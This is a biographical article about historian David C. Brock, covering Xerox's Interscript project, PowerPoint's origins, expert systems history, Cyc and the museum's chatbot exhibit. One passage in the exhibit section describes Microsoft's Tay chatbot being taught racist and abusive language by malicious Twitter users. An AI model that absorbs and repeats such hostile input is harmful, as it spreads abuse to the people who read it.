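This was harder because an editable document's layout keeps changing along with its wording. A simple editor also had to be able to change the parts it understood and leave the rest intact. The Interscript team represented the possible layouts as a tree of templates, from general to specific, and wrote rules for pouring the text into them.

The project stopped in early 1984, and Brock asked its leaders why. Lampson told him by telephone that it had been "naïve" about how complex editable documents are. Jim Mitchell thought the approach had great promise and that Xerox should have pursued it harder. Brock pointed to another cause. Taylor had resigned as head of the laboratory at the end of 1983, and half the technical staff soon followed. That explains why the work stopped when it did, but not whether it would have succeeded. Lampson also observed that nobody has solved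 the problem since, which gives his view some support. Brock was using the material for a book about how people made computers write.

### The origins of PowerPoint

PowerPoint was the center's first pilot project. Dennis Austin, one of the program's main developers, had given the museum his records, and the center interviewed him and his colleague Tom Rudkin.

In *Slide Logic*, Brock asked why several companies had started selling presentation software at about the same time. He counted roughly a dozen such programs between 1982 and 1987, the year PowerPoint appeared. He explained their emergence using the three "logics" that he and Lécuyer had applied to the microchip. The competitive logic was the fight for a share of the growing personal computer software market. The market logic was the working life of managers, who by one estimate spent four-fifths of their time in meetings. The material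 logic was the graphics that personal computers could by then produce and the spreadsheet and charting programs that people already used.

The early programs fit this account well. In 1982 Lotus released Executive Briefing System, which turned saved screen images of charts into a slide show on an Apple II. Todd Agulnick wrote the code at age 14. A rival program, Screen Director, came with a slide projector's hand control adapted to plug into an Apple III. Hoo-Min Toong and Amar Gupta of MIT highly praised a third program, ExecuVision, in a 1984 engineering journal article. Brock found from company records that Toong had founded the firm behind ExecuVision, a fact the article did not mention.

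The scheme is looser for software than it was for silicon. Material logic, once limited to silicon and its tools, now covers computers, operating systems and other people's programs, so almost any technical circumstance could count. Brock also accepts that the logics do not determine outcomes, which makes the explanation hard to test. It explains why there were so many similar products better than it explains why PowerPoint beat them.

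Brock covered that part of the story in *The Improbable Origins of PowerPoint*, which IEEE Spectrum posted on 31 October 2017. Forno (2017) circulated the article on a mailing list the next day with the byline "By David C. Brock", and Boing Boing's *How PowerPoint was created* (2017) also credits Brock.

Two marketing managers, Rob Campbell and Taylor Pohlman, left Apple in 1982 to found Forethought. They planned to bring Alto-style graphical software to the IBM PC. The available computers were too weak or sold too poorly, and Oracle needed another year to deliver the database code. Nearly out of money, Forethought turned to publishing other people's programs and did well with a database, FileMaker. This gave Robert Gaskins, the head of product development, the chance to develop presentation software with Austin and Rudkin. The source code includes Apple's routines for handling text, which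 shows how much they relied on the Macintosh.

Forethought sold $1 million worth of PowerPoint in the first month, April 1987, and Microsoft bought the company for $14 million just over three months after the launch. Rival programs still outsold PowerPoint for several years. Brock puts the turning point in 1990, when Microsoft began selling Word, Excel and PowerPoint together for $1,000, after charging about $500 for each. Most customers wanted Word and Excel anyway, so PowerPoint was in effect free, which suggests that it owed its dominance more to Microsoft's pricing than to its design.

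### Director of curatorial affairs and Finnigan Fellow

Brock was director of curatorial affairs by March 2023, when the note under his Alto essay gave him that title, and he remained director of the Software History Center. The museum's profile of him doesn't give a starting date or list of duties for either post, but his work in them has included interviews, articles and public events. He has also helped open collections to researchers. While still known only as the center's director, he announced in *Digital Equipment Corporation Collection at the Computer History Museum* that historians could use the company's records, which fill 1,343 boxes. Kirsten Tashev holds the museum's senior curatorial post; its 2025 report names her as chief curatorial and exhibitions officer.

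The Robert and Bette Finnigan fellowship is probably more recent, since it is absent from the 2023 note and the museum used the title in February 2026. The profile has no description of what the fellowship involves.

The scale of the museum's recent collecting is clearer than Brock's part in it. In the year to June 2025, staff recorded 27 oral histories and accepted historical material from 97 donors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sharing Our Collection* (2025). The museum also recorded interviews on artificial intelligence and opened an exhibition on chatbots. Kossow donated a chip from about 1977 that had turned up on eBay, and Carver Mead and Ivan Sutherland identified it as a product of their programme at Caltech. Staff also moved 267,924 catalogue records to a new database to prepare for OpenCHM, an online collection portal that the Computer History Museum (2026) launched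 on 21 January 2026.

The evening before the launch, Brock interviewed the historian W. Patrick McCray on the museum's stage about *ReadMe*, McCray's history of books that explained computing to the public. The Computer History Museum's *Read Me* (2026) summarises the conversation. One of McCray's chapters covers Donald Knuth's work on digital typesetting, which is close to the subject of Brock's own book project. Knuth was sitting in front of the stage. McCray started the book during the pandemic, hoping to avoid travelling to archives, but he ended up relying on them. He urged people to donate their papers.

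## Work and public views on artificial intelligence

Much of Brock's work on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns expert systems, which dominated commercial AI in the 1980s. These programs apply rules and facts gathered from specialists to problems in a narrow field. Brock has compared their rise with the later enthusiasm for machine learning, in which programmers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules.

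### How an expert system works

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, developed many of the early expert systems with his students. One of them, Mycin, diagnosed blood infections. A simplified rule for such a program might read: if the bacteria hold a violet dye called Gram's stain, are round, and grow in chains, then they are probably streptococci. Given a laboratory report, the program checks the three conditions. If all are met, it adds the conclusion to the facts of the case, and another rule can use that fact to choose an antibiotic. A doctor who doubts the advice can look at the rules that led to it.

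The part of the program that does this checking is separate from the rules. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Feigenbaum's group took the checking part out of Mycin and made it a "shell" for rules from other fields. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, drafted the rules and ran them on test cases. If the program wrongly named streptococci, the engineer could trace its reasoning back to the faulty rule and ask the expert what the rule lacked, perhaps a fourth condition.

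The most famous commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders for VAX computers into instructions for the factory. The first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh, DEC said that XCON and a companion program saved it over $40 million a year.

### The 2017 panel and the 2018 article

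In 2017 Brock moderated a panel on this history at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco. The speakers were Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan, Randall Davis and Eric Horvitz, all former presidents of the association who had worked on expert systems. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *AAAI-17 Invited Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) history*, begins with a then-recent New York Times Magazine article, "The Great A.I. Awakening". The title referred to the commercial success of neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that adjust their connections to fit examples. According to the entry, people who saw this as AI's great moment were forgetting earlier ones.

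The entry draws its evidence from writing of the 1980s. In 1985 Allen Newell, the association's first president, called expert systems "the major advance in the field during the last decade". The trade paper Computerworld wrote that they had brought society to "the brink of a massive application of artificial intelligence". The entry dates the excitement from roughly 1970 to 1993 and compares it with the excitement over neural networks in 2017, among both researchers and the public. According to the entry, the software industry later absorbed expert systems until they were "omnipresent but unnoted".

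These quotations show that people in the two periods spoke with similar excitement. They are weak evidence that the technologies will have similar histories, because people have also been excited about inventions that lasted.

Brock developed the comparison in *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), an essay in AI Magazine based on the panel. He argues that much of the enthusiasm for machine learning, and much of the commercial interest in it, had a precedent in the expert systems community. He also thinks that AI researchers can learn from how their predecessors dealt with "intelligibility and instrumentality". Roughly, intelligibility is whether people can understand how a thing works, and instrumentality is whether it is useful. The streptococcus rule is intelligible because a doctor can read it and disagree with it. A neural network may give better answers,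 but its workings are numbers that nobody can read in that way. This part of Brock's argument would hold even if machine learning never collapsed as expert systems did.

The panellists knew the subject firsthand, but they also had reason to feel that the field had forgotten them. Feigenbaum had co-founded three companies and had a stake in how historians explained what became of the industry.

### The pioneers explain the decline

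The Software History Center co-sponsored a larger meeting at the museum on 14 and 15 May 2018. Brock moderated it with Burton Grad, a former General Electric and IBM employee who had co-founded a volunteer group on the history of the software industry. It was the group's fourteenth meeting of pioneers. In the transcript of the opening session, the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Grad asks the participants for memories that are not already in books. Brock says he will play "a supporting role", and he keeps track of who speaks next. The transcripts therefore record the pioneers' views and include little about Brock's own.

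Grad was most interested in the business side. Like expert systems, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, came out of universities and research laboratories. He wanted to know why relational databases had grown into an enormous industry and expert systems had not. The Computer History Museum's transcript of the session on the decline, *AI* (2018), contains at least half a dozen answers.

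Feigenbaum repeated an explanation that the president of Fujitsu Laboratories had given him in 1987, that "it's too hard to get the knowledge". He also blamed management, saying that AI had been too obscure in the early 1980s to attract the best executives. IntelliCorp, one of his companies, went through five chief executives in a few years. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil services company Schlumberger, suggested that the software tools on sale gave little help with the hardest job, getting the knowledge into the system. Feigenbaum agreed, saying, "We were selling reasoning, not answers."

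Doug Lenat thought the tools were too difficult. He had advised Inference and loved its product, ART, but its customers usually began by turning off the advanced features because they did not understand them. Brad Allen, who had helped build ART, remembered sales of a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped. He called this an illusion, because federal money had inflated the market and the customers were early adopters who soon decided that the software cost too much or that they could do the work themselves.

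Grad suggested that the founders failed because they were academics. Paul Harmon, who had covered the industry in a newsletter, replied that the firms selling tools for personal computers and mainframes were not academic, and that the whole market had faded at about the same time. He believed there had never been enough demand. When Grad asked whether the others agreed that this was the main cause, Lenat and Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp's predecessor, said no.

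Founders have an obvious reason to blame bad management rather than lack of demand, since that leaves the value of their invention intact. Feigenbaum's remark about selling reasoning is more persuasive because it counts against his own companies. Brian McCune, who built systems for the military, gave the best example on the other side. He had delivered a signal analysis system for $1 million, and five years later a senior official told him it had saved $500 million. But McCune could not say much about the system, so nobody can check the figure.

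Harmon also said that in the 2000s some of the old expert systems vendors found a new market in "business rules". Banks and government agencies paid them to turn procedures from existing rule books into software, and Wells Fargo at one time had 300 people working on such rules. The technique was much the same, but nobody had to get the knowledge from a specialist. The technique's success in this form supports the Fujitsu president's answer and counts against the view that poor executives were the only problem.

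Another exchange is relevant to Brock's profession. Hansen Hsu, his colleague at the center, recalled asking Peter Hart what had happened to the knowledge that Hart's company, Syntelligence, had built into its systems. That knowledge never returned to the universities after the company was sold, and later researchers had to work much of it out again. An interview can show that the lost rules existed and what they were for, though it cannot restore them.

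### Haigh's account of a bubble

Haigh attended the meeting and admitted that he had known nothing about the industry beforehand. Most of the firms had found real customers and reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million, whereas he had expected to hear about firms that used up their investors' money without ever having a real business. He suggested that they had set out to sell a general-purpose engine, as the database companies did, but had ended up as specialised service firms, which are much harder to expand.

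He repeated the comparison with databases in his later column for Communications of the ACM, adding that by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. Companies that had bought software to replace scarce experts found that they needed new experts to maintain it, and few could afford to do as DEC did.

Haigh describes the 1980s as a bubble that governments helped to inflate. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, an ambitious plan for new kinds of computer, and Feigenbaum led a successful campaign to present it as a threat to the American economy. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" among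 people who had been in the field for more than about four years. He imagined the startups failing and funding disappearing. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and Haigh reckons that the slump that followed lasted two decades.

Haigh and Brock agree that expert systems were a major episode. The catalogue entry for Brock's panel stresses the survival of the technology, while Haigh stresses the collapse of the industry, and both can be true. Smith told the 2018 meeting that papers on practical AI had stopped discussing expert systems because everybody used them. That claim is harder to establish than the number of companies that disappeared, because almost any program contains if-then rules and a loose definition of an expert system would include many of them.

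### Where the comparison with machine learning fails

The main weakness in the comparison became clear in the last session of the meeting, which dealt with machine learning. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) transcript, Feigenbaum said his group wanted "a gold bar" from a doctor, meaning expertise and good judgment packed together. Machine learning works with "gold dust", a huge number of examples that each contain very little. His group's system for lung disease had 400 rules and drew on about 215 cases. Friedland pointed out that the cases were useful only because a doctor had explained the reasoning behind each diagnosis. A newer program for skin disease had learned from photographs labeled only with the name of the condition, and Feigenbaum said it could diagnose skin lesions better than doctors.

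Machine learning gets around the obstacle that the Fujitsu president had described. According to Smith, this became possible because computers had become at least ten thousand times more powerful, the internet supplied thousands of examples of almost everything, and programmers could start from free software libraries. His own projects had never had enough labelled examples to try machine learning. In the first column of his series in Communications of the ACM, Haigh called the change "a profound break" with the methods behind earlier waves of hype. The most likely reason that expert systems failed is therefore little reason to predict that machine learning will fail.

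A second difference is that an expert system starts from what its specialists already believe, while a program that learns from data or from playing against itself can find something they missed. Harmon described how DeepMind's program for the board game Go had played moves that experts had considered and rejected, and how a leading player then adopted them.

Parts of the comparison still apply. Allen's million dollars a month is a good warning that heavy spending by curious customers does not prove lasting demand. Brock's point about intelligibility also holds up well, and Denny Brown, an early employee of the expert systems company Teknowledge, gave the meeting an everyday example of it. People who sort newborn chicks by sex cannot explain how they do it. They train a beginner by letting him guess and telling him whether he is right. Brown said machine learning works the same way and gives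 good answers without reasons, which disappointed those who wanted to build "systems that explain themselves". Chatbots will now explain themselves when asked, but a fluent explanation may not describe how the program reached its answer.

### Lenat and Cyc

Lenat had proposed a different solution to the weaknesses of expert systems. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) complained that large programs were brittle, breaking down on problems their builders had not foreseen. Lenat's favourite example, retold in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), was a program that diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles. The program presumably had rules about symptoms but none stating that cars do not catch diseases.

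Cyc was Lenat's attempt to write down by hand the common sense that computers lacked. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives examples, such as that people get wet in the rain and that parents are older than their children. Lenat estimated that the job would take about 2,000 years of human effort, after which the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. He began it at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium set up in response to Japan, and a private company took it over in 1994. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules. Haigh concludes that the grand vision never came about, perhaps because nobody could make so large a body of knowledge consistent.

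Brock has helped to preserve the evidence on Cyc. Lenat took part in the 2018 meeting, which covered the consortium's investment and revenues and its relations with the Defense Department, according to the contents list of the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019). Brock later interviewed Lenat at length in Austin, Texas, on 10 and 11 February 2022 (Computer History Museum, *Lenat, Doug oral history part 1 of 2* and *Lenat, Doug oral history part 2 of 2*, both 2022). Lenat died in August 2023, so historians can no longer ask him about the meeting's rival explanations.

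### Chatbots Decoded

Brock has also written about earlier comparisons of computers with minds. *Thinking about Machines and Thinking* (Brock, 2021) discusses a conference held in Paris in January 1951. It opens with Alwin Walther, a German mathematician whose computing institute the Nazi regime had supported. A version of the essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds*, describes the conference as influential and as treating the computer both as a model of the human mind and as a machine to be modeled on it.

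Brock and Marc Weber curated "Chatbots Decoded", an exhibit on programs that converse with people, which opened on 20 November 2024. Brock said in NBC San Diego's *New AI exhibit at Computer History Museum in Bay Area* that it was meant to show that the idea of computers "being things that we can talk to" has a long history. The Computer History Museum's opening announcement (2024) describes a 2,000-square-foot space with more than 30 artifacts, including talking toys and a prototype of Amazon's Echo speaker. Visitors can try ELIZA, an early chatbot, talk to a humanoid robot called Ameca, and vote in polls about AI. Companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied objects and images.

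Despite that support, the four ideas that Brock picked out in the Computer History Museum's *Behind the Scenes* are not especially flattering to the industry. The first is how much human labour goes into chatbots, which Brock considers "crucial for the public to understand". Many of the people who prepare the data and help to keep the systems safe for users in richer countries work in the global South for low pay. He says that much of this work "can be exploitative or even harmful". He also praises Karya, a nonprofit organisation that he says is finding an ethical way to use AI work against poverty in India. The exhibit includes an interview with an Indian AI worker, Baby Rajaram Bokale. Brock gives no wages or numbers of workers, so his remarks don't show how large the problem is or how far Karya's approach could reduce it.

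His second theme is the "Ideology Machine". Brock is fascinated that psychologists and psychiatrists made some of the earliest chatbots. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson built a chatbot-like system to model political thought and other motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they already want. It imitated a steadfast supporter of Barry Goldwater, the ultraconservative American senator. Abelson wanted to reproduce how a partisan thinks, while Feigenbaum was collecting the knowledge of scientists and doctors in the same years. Brock does not claim that today's chatbots descend from Abelson's program.

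Under the heading "The Trouble with Humans", Brock discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. After Microsoft connected it to Twitter, malicious users quickly taught it to produce racist, misogynist, homophobic and antisemitic language. Most discussion is about making chatbots safe for people, but Brock asks about "keeping chatbots safe from us". He says that defending them against such attacks has become a major part of selling AI and of AI safety. This reversal is clever, but it understates Microsoft's responsibility. The company chose to let strangers train its program in public, and the abuse harmed the people who read it.

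The last theme explains why the exhibit contains a stuffed parrot. Critics call a language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, a "stochastic parrot" to imply that it recombines text by probability without understanding it. Brock contrasts this view with that of experts who call chatbots "emergent learners, that actually do understand things about the world". He asks "Which is it?" and calls this the key question about today's chatbots. He says that much of the future depends on the answer, but he does not give one. His wording offers only two choices, although a chatbot might understand some subjects and merely imitate understanding in others. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The parrot view has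 since become very hard to defend for mathematics, because no existing text contained a proof to repeat.
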